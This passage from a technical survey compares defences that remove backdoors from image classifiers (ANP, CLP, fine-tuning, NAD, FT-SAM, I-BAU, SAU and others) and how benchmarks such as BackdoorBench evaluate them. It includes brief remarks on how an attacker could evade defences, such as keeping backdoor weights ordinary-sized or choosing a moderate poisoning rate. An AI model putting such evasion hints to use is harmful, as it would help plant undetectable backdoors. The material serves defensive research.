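| Picture with the trigger after pruning B | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

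On a clean picture, B's weighted input and its bias almost cancel. A change of 40% to each therefore raises B's output more than eightfold, while it changes A's output by only 40%. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) assumes that backdoor neurons in real networks are similarly sensitive, and looks for them with a mask $m$ that holds one number between 0 and 1 for each neuron:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\ b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

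Here $L$ is the average loss on clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the $n$ neurons, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the disturbances, each at most $\epsilon$ in size. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images. In the example, it prevents the defender from removing A but gives little reason to remove B, because B hardly affects the scores of a clean picture. The second term stays large until the defender removes B. Wu and Wang likewise found that, in a real network, no mask value came close to 0 without the second term.

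The defender starts with every mask value at 1, alternates between worsening the disturbance and improving the mask, and then prunes the neurons whose mask values have fallen below 0.2. Wu and Wang set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\epsilon$ to 0.4. ANP can work with few clean images because it only has to choose among the 4,810 neurons of a ResNet-18, rather than retrain its 11 million weights. With 500 images from CIFAR-10, ANP reduced the ASR of the Blended attack from 100% to 0.46%. It reduced the ASR to less than 1% for four of the other five attacks and to 3.98% for the label-consistent attack, and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.5 points.

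In a small network for handwritten digits, removing two neurons from the second layer left an ASR of 0.43% and a clean accuracy of 99.04%. Removing 150 neurons from a later, fully connected layer worked less well and reduced accuracy more.

The settings matter more than these results suggest. When Wu and Wang searched for the worst disturbance in ten steps instead of one, the ASR of Blended rose from 0.46% to 31.34%. They explain that at $\epsilon = 0.4$ a thorough search makes so many neurons look suspicious that the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. With the smaller limit of 0.1, the ten-step search lowered the ASR from 65.19% to 0.90%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR to see which setting worked. Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a known attack such as BadNets and reusing them. This worked in their tests, but Zhu and colleagues later used ANP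 with five times as much clean data and still measured an ASR of 57.38% for Blended and 97.24% for SIG.

### Pruning from the weights alone

A trigger changes an image only a little but changes the model's answer completely. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) reasoned that some part of the network must greatly amplify this small change. They looked for that part among the network's channels, each of which applies one filter across the whole image.

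The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. Computing it exactly for a channel deep inside a network is difficult, but an upper limit follows from the weights:

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}}\ \le\ \|w_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}}\ \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

The function $F_k^{(l)}$ maps an image to the output of channel $k$ in layer $l$, and $w_k^{(l)}$ contains that channel's weights. The factor $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch its input. The product of these factors over earlier layers is the same for all channels in a layer, so the defender only has to compare the channels' own weights. Channel Lipschitzness based pruning (CLP) computes one number per channel from these weights and removes every channel whose number exceeds the layer's mean by more than $u$ standard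 deviations.

CLP needs no clean images. On CIFAR-10, with $u = 3$, it reduced the average ASR of seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81% and clean accuracy by 0.67 percentage points. The highest remaining ASR was 9.88%, for the Input-aware attack. The calculation took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

CLP's pruning rule can remove all the backdoor channels in a layer only if they make up a small share of it. In any set of numbers, at most a fraction $1/(1+u^2)$ can lie more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean. CLP can therefore remove at most a tenth of a layer's channels at $u = 3$, and at most one in 26 at $u = 5$, the setting for Tiny ImageNet. If backdoor channels made up a fifth of a layer, they would raise the mean and standard deviation so much that CLP would miss some or all of them.

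Lowering $u$ would catch more backdoor channels but also remove useful ones, and a defender without data can't check how much accuracy is left. Zheng and colleagues found that values between 3 and 4 suited most networks, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. CLP also did less well when few images carried the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the label-consistent attack kept an ASR of about 10%. A malicious trainer could presumably also evade CLP by keeping the weights of the backdoor channels at an ordinary size.

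### Why fine-tuning may hardly change the backdoor

Fine-tuning is meant to remove the backdoor by training the model further on images without the trigger. This often works for a simple patch, but it was less effective against Blended on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model for 100 epochs on 2,500 clean images at the original learning rate, and the ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%.

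They explain that the trojan model already classifies clean images well, so its loss on them is close to a minimum and the gradients that should change the weights are tiny. They identified backdoor neurons by the average change in a neuron's output when the trigger appears, a measure from Zheng and colleagues. In the last convolutional layer, fine-tuning barely changed the weights of most of the 512 neurons, and the gradients of backdoor neurons were no larger than those of the others.

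Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Pruning alone, as in the first step of fine-pruning, left the Blended attack with an ASR of 99.31%. Fine-tuning alone left 82.22%, but pruning followed by fine-tuning left 8.32%. Pruning had lowered clean accuracy from 93.44% to 81.25%, so the model again made errors on clean images, and fine-tuning probably had to change the weights more to correct them.

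A higher learning rate also moves the weights further. When Wu and Wang doubled the rate, the ASR of the Blended attack after fine-tuning fell from 47.17% to 10.20%. Clean accuracy also dropped, from 92.12% to 88.98%, because 500 images are too few for the model to relearn everything this training destroys.

### Copying the attention of a fine-tuned teacher

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, use fine-tuning only to prepare a teacher. The defender fine-tunes one copy of the trojan model on clean images and freezes it. A second copy, the student, then trains on the same images and has to match both their labels and the teacher's attention maps. An attention map shows where in the picture a layer responds most strongly, and NAD computes it by adding up the squared outputs of all channels at each position:

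$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[\ell\big(f_S(x),y\big)+\beta\sum_{l}\Big\|\frac{A_T^l(x)}{\|A_T^l(x)\|_2}-\frac{A_S^l(x)}{\|A_S^l(x)\|_2}\Big\|_2\Big]$$

$A_T^l$ and $A_S^l$ are the teacher's and the student's attention maps at layer $l$, and $\beta$ weights the comparison between them. The defender assumes that a trojan model's attention differs from a fine-tuned model's, and that correcting the difference on clean images will also weaken the response to the trigger.

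With 5% of the training data, NAD reduced the average ASR of six attacks (five on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB) from 99.04% to 7.22%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 37.36%. After NAD, the highest ASR was 19.63%, for TrojanNN, and clean accuracy was 2.66 points lower on average.

A student can end up with less of a backdoor than a teacher that has only been fine-tuned, which seems odd. Li and colleagues say that distillation aligns the neurons that respond to the trigger with those that respond to meaningful content. The small gradients that Zhu and colleagues observed may be another reason. Even when the student classifies every clean image correctly, its attention can still differ from the teacher's, so training continues to change its weights.

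Li and colleagues also improved these results by setting $\beta$ to a different value for each attack, which a real defender couldn't do as well. Against Blended on CIFAR-10, they report an ASR of 4.04%, while Zhu and colleagues measured 55.04% with the same share of clean data and a larger network. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) also concluded in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that NAD left too much attack success. Their method compares both the attention maps and how the maps of different layers relate to each other.

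### Making large weights move

Zhu and colleagues noticed that backdoor neurons tend to have unusually large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, uses sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that favours weights whose neighbours also give a low loss:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\varepsilon\|_2\le\rho}\ L(w+\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\approx\rho\,\frac{T_w^2\,\nabla L(w)}{\|T_w\nabla L(w)\|_2}$$

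$L$ is again the loss on clean images, and $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix with the absolute value of every weight. For each batch of images, the defender does the following:

1. Shift the weights by $\varepsilon$, which increases the loss.
2. Compute the gradient at the shifted weights.
3. Return to the original weights and update them with this gradient.

The shift introduces new errors, so the gradient no longer vanishes just because the model fits the clean images. $T_w^2$ contains the squares of the weights, so a weight twice as large moves four times as far for the same gradient. FT-SAM therefore affects large weights most, whether or not they belong to the backdoor.

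FT-SAM's inner step resembles the perturbation step in ANP. ANP removes the neurons that react most strongly to the perturbation, whereas FT-SAM fine-tunes the whole model to withstand it.

The table compares plain fine-tuning with FT-SAM on CIFAR-10, using 500, 2,500 or 5,000 clean images. Each cell gives the ASR in per cent, first after plain fine-tuning and then after FT-SAM.

| Attack | 500 images | 2,500 images | 5,000 images |
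|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 6.1 / 1.3 | 1.7 / 1.6 | 1.2 / 1.3 |
| WaNet | 9.8 / 0.9 | 1.3 / 1.0 | 1.5 / 0.8 |
| Input-aware | 69.5 / 0.8 | 65.9 / 1.1 | 10.4 / 0.9 |
| Blended | 88.0 / 3.0 | 82.2 / 4.9 | 77.2 / 3.9 |
| SSBA | 94.9 / 1.5 | 90.0 / 2.8 | 65.3 / 2.6 |
| LF | 98.9 / 4.6 | 93.9 / 3.8 | 69.2 / 3.8 |
| TrojanNN | 99.7 / 4.4 | 35.5 / 4.1 | 99.6 / 2.5 |

More clean data usually helps plain fine-tuning, but not always. For TrojanNN, doubling the data from 2,500 to 5,000 images raised the ASR from 35.5% to 99.6%, which suggests that the result of a single run depends a lot on chance. FT-SAM left an ASR below 5% in every case.

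Across ten attacks, FT-SAM with 2,500 clean images reduced the average ASR from 95.71% to 2.47% and raised average clean accuracy from 91.24% to 92.10%. The accuracy gain came entirely from the two clean-label attacks, whose trojan models started at about 84.5%. At a poisoning rate of 10%, these attacks altered every image of the target class, because CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes. The models had probably not learned to recognise that class without the trigger, and fine-tuning on clean images corrected this. For the other eight attacks, FT-SAM lowered clean accuracy by about 0.5 points on average. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy by an average of 4.2 points and left an ASR of 1.16%.

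Fine-tuning on clean images to recover the accuracy lost in pruning can strengthen a weakened backdoor. ANP reduced the ASR of LF to 26.38%, but plain fine-tuning afterwards raised it to 63.33%. The ASR of SSBA rose from 16.18% to 35.46%. With FT-SAM instead of plain fine-tuning, the ASR fell to 4.00% for LF and 4.16% for SSBA.

### Unlearning a reconstructed trigger

A defender who knew the trigger could add it to clean images, keep the true labels and train the model on them until the trigger no longer changed its predictions. Neural Cleanse does this with a reconstructed trigger, a small pattern that makes the model assign images to the class that the method has flagged. The defender can instead prune the neurons that this pattern activates.

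The repair assumes that only a few classes are targets and that the reconstruction closely resembles the real trigger. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 5,000 clean images from CIFAR-10. The repair lowered the ASR of BadNets from 98.28% to 8.76%, but the ASR of a smooth trigger covering the whole image was still 46.88% afterwards. When BadNets mapped every class to the next one, the ASR fell only from 85.02% to 82.88%. When the attacker used seven triggers for seven target classes, Neural Cleanse found no trigger to unlearn.

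### One disturbance for all images

Zeng and colleagues' own method, I-BAU, doesn't look for a target class. It searches for a single disturbance that makes the model misclassify as many clean images as possible, in whatever way, and trains the model to resist it:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

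Adversarial retraining, the most effective of the five defences in TrojanZoo, has nearly the same objective as I-BAU. It finds a separate $\delta$ for each image, whereas I-BAU finds one for all $n$ images, which would also share a fixed trigger. A model trained to resist only shared disturbances may lose less clean accuracy. Adversarial retraining lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 to 11.4 points in TrojanZoo. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, which used different networks and attacks, I-BAU lowered it by 1.3 to 2.5 points against seven attacks with a single target class, by 6.0 points when BadNets mapped every class to the next one, and by 8.5 points when the attacker used seven triggers for seven target classes.

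I-BAU also allows perturbations as large as an opaque patch, which TrojanZoo's adversarial retraining did not. Zeng and colleagues limit only the perturbation's L2 norm, to 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white patch of 3 × 3 pixels on a grey background has a norm of 2.6, well below that limit.

Using one disturbance for all images may also explain why a few clean images can be enough. For linear models, Zeng and colleagues prove an upper bound on how often a disturbance causes errors on new images. The bound's main terms shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, and it lacks the factor of $\sqrt d$ found in the bound for separate disturbances, where $d$ is the number of values in an image ($\sqrt d$ is about 55 for CIFAR-10). Their result for neural networks is weaker and contains extra terms that grow with $n$.

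The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate between finding the worst $\delta$ and training against it. When Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times with an existing method for finding shared disturbances, the ASR fell slowly and varied widely between runs. They attribute part of this to treating $\delta$ as fixed while the weights change. I-BAU uses a gradient with a second term:

$$\nabla\psi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta H(\delta,\theta)+(\nabla_\theta\,\delta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\delta H(\delta,\theta)$$

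The first term is the usual gradient for a fixed disturbance. The second accounts for how changing the weights also changes which disturbance is worst. This second term matters only because a real search stops early. At an exact maximum inside the size limit, $\nabla_\delta H$ would be zero and the term would disappear.

But Zeng and colleagues' formula for $\nabla_\theta\,\delta$ is exact only at such a maximum, so their correction is approximate wherever it has any effect. The case for it is mainly experimental. In their tests, I-BAU was more stable than the simple alternation and often lowered the ASR sharply in a single round.

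On GTSRB, with 5,000 clean images, I-BAU reduced the ASR of seven attacks from at least 99% to between 0.2% and 5.1%, and clean accuracy rose slightly each time. On CIFAR-10, the residual ASR was higher, between 3.4% and 18.3%. Zeng and colleagues consider values near 10% acceptable because a model guessing at random would produce them, but these models were not guessing, since their clean accuracy was about 83%. Unless the test included images of the target class, an ASR of 12% or 13% means that some of the backdoor remained.

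With only 100 clean images, I-BAU reduced a watermark trigger's ASR to 4.0%, though clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. Image size may limit I-BAU more than the amount of data does. Zhu and colleagues measured an average residual ASR of 5.73% for I-BAU on CIFAR-10 and 60.54% on Tiny ImageNet, perhaps because a shared disturbance is harder to find in larger images.

### Mistakes that two models share

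Adversarial retraining and I-BAU also train the model against disturbances unrelated to the backdoor, since disturbances can fool clean models too. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) proposes SAU, which tries to pick out the relevant disturbances by comparing the original trojan model with the copy under repair. It searches for altered images that both models misclassify in the same way, and trains the copy to stop making these shared mistakes. This assumes that such images exploit what remains of the backdoor, because the copy inherited it from the original.

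On a hard dataset, where the trojan model classified only 45.4% of clean images correctly, SAU reduced the ASR of BadNets from 99.98% to 0.00%. Clean accuracy fell to 39.95%, and recovery accuracy was only 6.27%. The model no longer assigned triggered images to the target class, but the trigger still had a strong effect, since the model misclassified nearly 94% of triggered images compared with about 60% of clean ones. If SAU can remove a shared mistake by replacing it with a different wrong answer, it does little to train the model to give the right one.

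The defence effectiveness rating for this result is 0.97, because the rating ignores recovery accuracy.

### A filter inside the network

A trojan model can be repaired without changing its existing weights. In *Neural Polarizer* (NeurIPS 2023), Zhu, Wei and colleagues insert one new layer near the end of the model and train only that layer. They assume that a triggered image still contains the features of its true class, and that a simple filter can separate these from the trigger's features.

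The new layer applies the same linear transformation to the channels at each position, and initially leaves its input unchanged. If the network has 512 channels at that point, this transformation has about 260,000 weights, roughly 2% of the number in a ResNet-18.

The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class, so the method uses stand-ins for both. For each clean image, the defender takes the wrong class to which the model gives the highest probability and computes a small disturbance that pushes the image towards it. Training then lowers the probability of this wrong class on the disturbed image and raises that of the true class, while clean images must keep their labels. This explicitly trains the model to recover the true class, unlike a method that only breaks the link to the target class. Because the defender chooses a likely target separately for each image, the method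 also covers attacks with many target classes. Zhu and colleagues used 5% of the training data.

A later version, *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025), also gives the filter the class that the trojan model predicts for the image, so the filter can treat an image classified as "aeroplane" differently from one classified as "cat". The trojan model must classify the image before the filter can run, which probably makes each classification slower.

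### Masks that can be inverted

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) combines pruning with simulated triggers. Like ANP and CLP, it looks for channels whose removal disables the backdoor, but it also checks the inverse mask, which removes the channels that clean images need and keeps those of the backdoor. If the two masks separate the channels correctly, the pruning mask leaves a working classifier and its inverse leaves a network that can do little except respond to the trigger.

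Most channels probably serve both purposes, so a strict division would destroy both networks. Each channel therefore has two numbers between 0 and 1, a mask value $a$ and a sharing value $s$:

$$a'=\sigma\big(k(a-0.5)\big)+s\,\sigma\big(k(0.5-a)\big),\qquad \bar a'=\sigma\big(k(0.5-a)\big)+s\,\sigma\big(k(a-0.5)\big)$$

Here $a'$ is the final mask, $\bar a'$ is its inverse, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, very steeply if $k$ is large. With $s = 0$, the mask keeps a channel with $a = 0.9$ and the inverse removes it, while the reverse holds for a channel with $a = 0.1$. With $s = 1$, both the mask and its inverse keep the channel.

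The defender first chooses masks so that, on clean images, the first network's predictions match the original model's and the second network's do not. The defender then alters each clean image until the original model's prediction changes and the second network makes the same new prediction. Because the second network has lost much of what it needs to classify clean images, the altered images are likely to exploit the backdoor. The defender adjusts the masks until the first network classifies the altered images correctly, then repeats the image alteration and mask adjustment.

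In most of the experiments, the original model assigned more of the altered images to the attacker's target class than expected by chance. Where this share was higher, the residual ASR was lower.

The experiments cover 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. The table shows the medians of three measures, each multiplied by 100 and best when close to zero: residual ASR / loss of clean accuracy / shortfall in correctly classifying triggered images.

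| Method | 2 clean images per class | 10 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 51.4 / 0.0 / 65.8 | 25.2 / 0.0 / 58.5 | 16.7 / 0.0 / 56.9 |
| Invertible masks | 5.6 / 17.3 / 38.9 | 4.7 / 9.8 / 28.5 | 4.2 / 6.5 / 21.2 |
| FT-SAM | 4.6 / 19.0 / 55.3 | 4.8 / 3.6 / 33.7 | 3.3 / 0.0 / 15.5 |
| SAU | 1.9 / 23.5 / 57.7 | 2.0 / 11.6 / 42.1 | 2.3 / 4.5 / 37.1 |

SAU has the lowest ASR of the four methods at every amount of data, but it returns the fewest triggered images to their true class among the three effective methods. The invertible masks recover the most triggered images with two or ten clean images per class. With 100 per class, FT-SAM recovers more and has no median loss of clean accuracy, so pruning has an advantage mainly when clean data are scarce. ANP preserves clean accuracy but leaves a median ASR of 16.7% even with 100 images per class, whereas Wu and Wang obtained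 ASRs below 1% on a single type of network.

Medians also hide the attacks that a method fails to stop. Dunnett and colleagues report that their masks are weak against Blended and SSBA. In a small trial on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the masks reduced the median ASR of BadNets to between 2.2% and 6.9% but left that of the Input-aware attack between 67.3% and 73.4%.

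## BackdoorBench: attack success left and accuracy lost

Two studies of the same sanitisation method can reach opposite conclusions. For example, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) almost eliminated the Blended attack in Wu and Wang's own tests, but not in tests by Zhu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench to make such results comparable by running every attack and defence with the same code, datasets and networks.

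The first edition of BackdoorBench, from 2022, tested 8 attacks against 9 defences. The 2024 edition tests 12 attacks against 16 defences at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. It covers four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet) and four networks (PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16). It has results for 11,492 pairs of attack and defence.

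A full grid would have 12 × 16 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 15,360 entries, so about a quarter are missing. Some of the missing entries can't exist. A clean-label attack can't poison more images than the target class contains, which on CIFAR-100 is 1% of the training set. ANP and two other pruning methods need batch normalisation layers, which some networks lack.

The latest version of the BackdoorBench paper appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in August 2025. It reports the same 11,492 evaluations as the January 2024 edition, and a public leaderboard lists the individual results. The software has since grown from 16 attacks and 27 defences to 20 attacks and 32 defences. The published comparison doesn't seem to include the newest methods, but researchers can run them with the software.

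Several of the 16 defences need the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have. Most of the others sanitise the model. BackdoorBench doesn't include the input transformations ShrinkPad, BDMAE, ZIP and REFINE, so its results can't show whether sanitisation works better than input transformation.

### Which attacks survive

With PreAct-ResNet18 and a poisoning rate of 5%, most defences leave clean accuracy close to that of the undefended model. They differ much more in how well they stop the attack. Wu and colleagues found that most defences easily remove BadNets, but that defence effectiveness ratings are low against Blended, one of the oldest attacks, on all four datasets.

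In the January 2024 edition, Wu and colleagues singled out ANP for performing well on the three datasets with small images or few classes, but much worse on Tiny ImageNet.

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), a preprint that audits the benchmark, gives more exact figures for CIFAR-10. It reran eight defences in BackdoorBench's own software with PreAct-ResNet18 and a 10% poisoning rate. It repeated each test with 5 to 11 random seeds and counted a backdoor as removed if the residual ASR was 5% or less.

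On BadNets, seven of the eight defences removed the backdoor in all 11 runs, and Neural Cleanse did so in 8. But fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD) together succeeded in only 1 of 69 attempts against Blended, LF, FTrojanNN and Refool, whose triggers cover the whole image.

In TrojanZoo, fine-pruning apparently removed Refool, which that paper calls Reflection. TrojanZoo's smaller trigger may explain the difference from BackdoorBench, which blends the reflection into the whole picture. TrojanZoo may also have given fine-pruning much more clean data.

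ANP brought the ASR to 5% or less in at least half of the runs on each of the seven attacks that Xu and colleagues tabulate. However, the test procedure chose ANP's pruning threshold using attack success on the test images, information that no real defender has. SAU and I-BAU also reached that ASR level on Blended in at least half of their runs.

FT-SAM isn't among these eight defences, but Zhu and colleagues tested it with the same dataset, poisoning rate and share of clean data. Its average ASR was less than half of I-BAU's, and its ASR stayed below 5% against all seven attacks in the comparison with plain fine-tuning. It therefore has the best claim to both a low average and a low worst-case ASR. However, Zhu and Wei developed FT-SAM and also co-wrote BackdoorBench, so this isn't an independent evaluation.

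### How many images return to their true class

Wu and colleagues also measured how far the sum of ASR and recovery accuracy falls short of 100%. The shortfall increased with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) to GTSRB (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). They conclude that more classes make recovery harder.

Much of this shortfall would occur without any backdoor. A normally trained PreAct-ResNet18 classifies 70.97% of clean images correctly on CIFAR-100 and 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet. Even if a defence made the model ignore the trigger, it would still misclassify roughly 29% of triggered images on CIFAR-100 and 42% on Tiny ImageNet. GTSRB is the exception, with a larger shortfall than CIFAR-10 despite higher clean accuracy (98.11% against 93.65%), so the number of classes may matter there.

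### When fewer poisoned images are harder to remove

Without a defence, poisoning more images usually raises the ASR. In BackdoorBench's CIFAR-10 results, the ASR left after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse often rises with the poisoning rate at first and then drops sharply. An attack that poisons 5% of the images can therefore survive a defence that stops it at 10%.

Wu and colleagues use the label-consistent attack to explain this. At a rate of 5%, the trojan model classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore had few errors to correct and hardly changed the weights. At 10%, the model got only 92% right, so fine-tuning changed the weights more and disturbed the backdoor. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' account of why gradients vanish during fine-tuning.

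But the example may not apply to every attack. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the label-consistent attack alters every CIFAR-10 training image of the target class, so the model may not recognise that class without the trigger. If the model failed on about 70% of that class, which is one of ten, accuracy would fall from 99% to 92%. At 5%, half of the class's training images are unaltered, so the model can learn the class normally.

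A dirty-label attack leaves the target class intact, and not every such attack is easy to remove, even at a poisoning rate of 10%. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning failed against Blended and LF at that rate.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the 2022 tests with five random seeds, the curves kept their shape for most methods. The shape can depend on the network, though. For NAD against BadNets, the residual ASR rose and then fell on VGG-19 and MobileNetV3-Large, but kept rising on DenseNet-161.

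ANP and I-BAU do fairly well at all five poisoning rates, with a few exceptions. Against SIG, ANP pruned 328 neurons at a 5% poisoning rate and 466 at 10%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a strongly trained backdoor makes its neurons easier to find. In the pruned model, the triggered images still formed their own cluster at 5% but had spread apart at 10%.

CLP usually leaves more attack success at higher poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues think this is because more neurons take part in the backdoor, which makes it harder to remove them all without losing accuracy. CLP's limit on how many channels it can remove from a layer would also contribute. Zheng and colleagues had reported the opposite for the label-consistent attack, which CLP removed less completely at a low poisoning rate.

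A defender normally doesn't know the poisoning rate, so testing only at 10% can make fine-tuning look safer than it is. An attacker who can choose the rate has a reason to prefer a moderate one.

### Settings that a defender can't tune

Wu and colleagues used the settings that a method's inventors recommend, or looked for settings that reproduced the inventors' published results. They then kept those settings for other datasets, networks and poisoning rates instead of searching for the best ones in each test. A defender who can't measure the ASR has no way to choose better settings. Wu and colleagues argue that sensitivity to settings should count as part of a method's performance.

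BackdoorBench later varied one setting per defence against BadNets and Blended at a 5% poisoning rate. The pruning thresholds of ANP and CLP strongly affected both ASR and clean accuracy. With NAD, only strong distillation reduced Blended's ASR, but making it too strong greatly reduced clean accuracy. I-BAU's results changed little, which helps a defender who has to choose the setting without knowing the attack.

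A defence's success also depends on the details of the attack. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that a model trained with the BadNets patch in one top corner also tended to react to the patch in the other top corner, but not in the bottom ones. This is most likely because BackdoorBench mirrors training images at random after adding the trigger, which teaches the model both positions. Mirroring the input image would therefore probably not stop this attack, although it reduced BadNets' success rate to about 1% in Li and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-100, the reaction to the other top corner disappeared.

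### A twin without the poison

A defence may lower a model's accuracy whether or not the model has a backdoor, as TrojanZoo's tests on a clean model showed. If a leaderboard reports only how much accuracy the backdoored model lost, readers can't tell how much of that loss is specific to the backdoor.

Xu and colleagues therefore train a twin for each trojan model, using the same recipe, learning schedule and random seed but no poison. They run the same defence on both and call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container, which is subtracted when weighing its contents. Abad and colleagues had already recommended testing defences without an attack.

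BackdoorBench's software doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins' training sets contain ten poisoned images among 50,000. When Xu and colleagues bypassed this restriction and used no poisoned images, the tare changed by at most 0.35 points. They accept a twin only if its ASR is below 5%.

If $Q$ is clean accuracy, $p$ the trojan model, $t$ its twin and $D$ the defence, the reported cost splits into two parts:

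$$\underbrace{Q(p)-Q(Dp)}_{\text{reported cost}}=\underbrace{\big[Q(t)-Q(Dt)\big]}_{\text{tare}}+\underbrace{\Big(\big[Q(p)-Q(Dp)\big]-\big[Q(t)-Q(Dt)\big]\Big)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The interaction is how much more accuracy the trojan model loses than the twin. Some papers measure the loss from the accuracy of a separate clean model instead of the trojan model, which adds a third term, the difference between the two starting accuracies.

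With fine-tuning on BadNets, for example, the twin's accuracy falls from 93.71% to 93.58%, so the tare is 0.13 points. The trojan model starts about two points lower, at 91.65%, and falls to 90.64%. Its reported accuracy loss of 1.01 points is the sum of the 0.13-point tare and a 0.88-point interaction.

The table gives the averages for all eight defences on BadNets, in percentage points. The last column gives the number of runs with a residual ASR of 5% or less. The averages cover only those runs.

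| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Interaction | Runs with ASR of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 | 11 of 11 (100%) |
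| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 | −23.8 | 11 of 11 (100%) |

Fine-pruning seems to raise the trojan model's accuracy slightly, but it lowers the clean twin's by about a point. SAU and I-BAU also reduce the twin's accuracy more than the trojan model's. ANP's tare is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 4.60 points. It rose to 6.44 points when Xu and colleagues chose the pruning threshold without using attack success, as a real defender would have to.

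ABL ruins most of the twins. It isolates the images the model learns fastest and then makes the model unlearn them. A twin has almost no poisoned images to isolate, so ABL presumably makes it unlearn ordinary ones.

Neural Cleanse's average tare includes the twins it left unchanged because it detected no backdoor. Forcing the repair on a clean model lowered accuracy by 3.40 points.

How much accuracy a defence takes from a clean model also depends on how much clean data the defender has. In a separate test, fine-pruning lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Papers that assume different amounts of clean data can therefore report very different accuracy losses for the same method.

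The trojan model and the twin start from different accuracies, so the interaction doesn't simply measure the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. Comparing the two models after the defence instead gives a difference of 2.94 points for fine-tuning, rather than 0.88. Xu and colleagues show that the data can't determine how much of either figure is due to the removal, so they publish the tare next to the reported accuracy loss without subtracting it.

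For somebody who sanitises every downloaded model as a precaution, the tare may matter more than the reported cost. If a share $q$ of the models have a backdoor, the average cost is

$$(1-q)\times\text{tare}+q\times\text{reported cost}$$

If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, the BadNets figures give an average accuracy loss of 0.14 points for fine-tuning and 1.04 for fine-pruning, although fine-pruning has the lower reported loss. Fine-pruning has the lower average loss only if more than about 43% of the models have a backdoor. Xu and colleagues found four such reversals on BadNets, but none recurred on WaNet or Blended.

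### Three attacks that start too low

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. Trainers usually lower it towards the end, which lets the weights settle and typically improves accuracy. BackdoorBench lowers it gradually over 100 epochs for most attacks.

WaNet, BPP and Input-aware use a different schedule, which lowers the learning rate at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training stops after 100 epochs, so the rate never falls. The original attack papers used such schedules for runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs without changing when the rate drops. Wu and colleagues listed the schedule for WaNet and Input-aware in their 2022 supplement.

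As a result, these trojan models have the lowest clean accuracies in 30 of the public leaderboard's 31 sets of CIFAR results with poisoning rates of 5% or less. Fine-tuning then raises their clean accuracy. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack itself had damaged some of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models, reducing one to 62.5% clean accuracy. Fine-tuning and NAD bring all the damaged and under-trained models to between 90.0% and 93.5%, almost regardless of their starting accuracy.

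Xu and colleagues tested whether the schedule was responsible by swapping it between WaNet and BadNets and changing nothing else. The table shows the twins' accuracy before the defence and the average tare of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD over 11 seeds, where a negative tare is a gain.

| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's clean accuracy (%) | Tare (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
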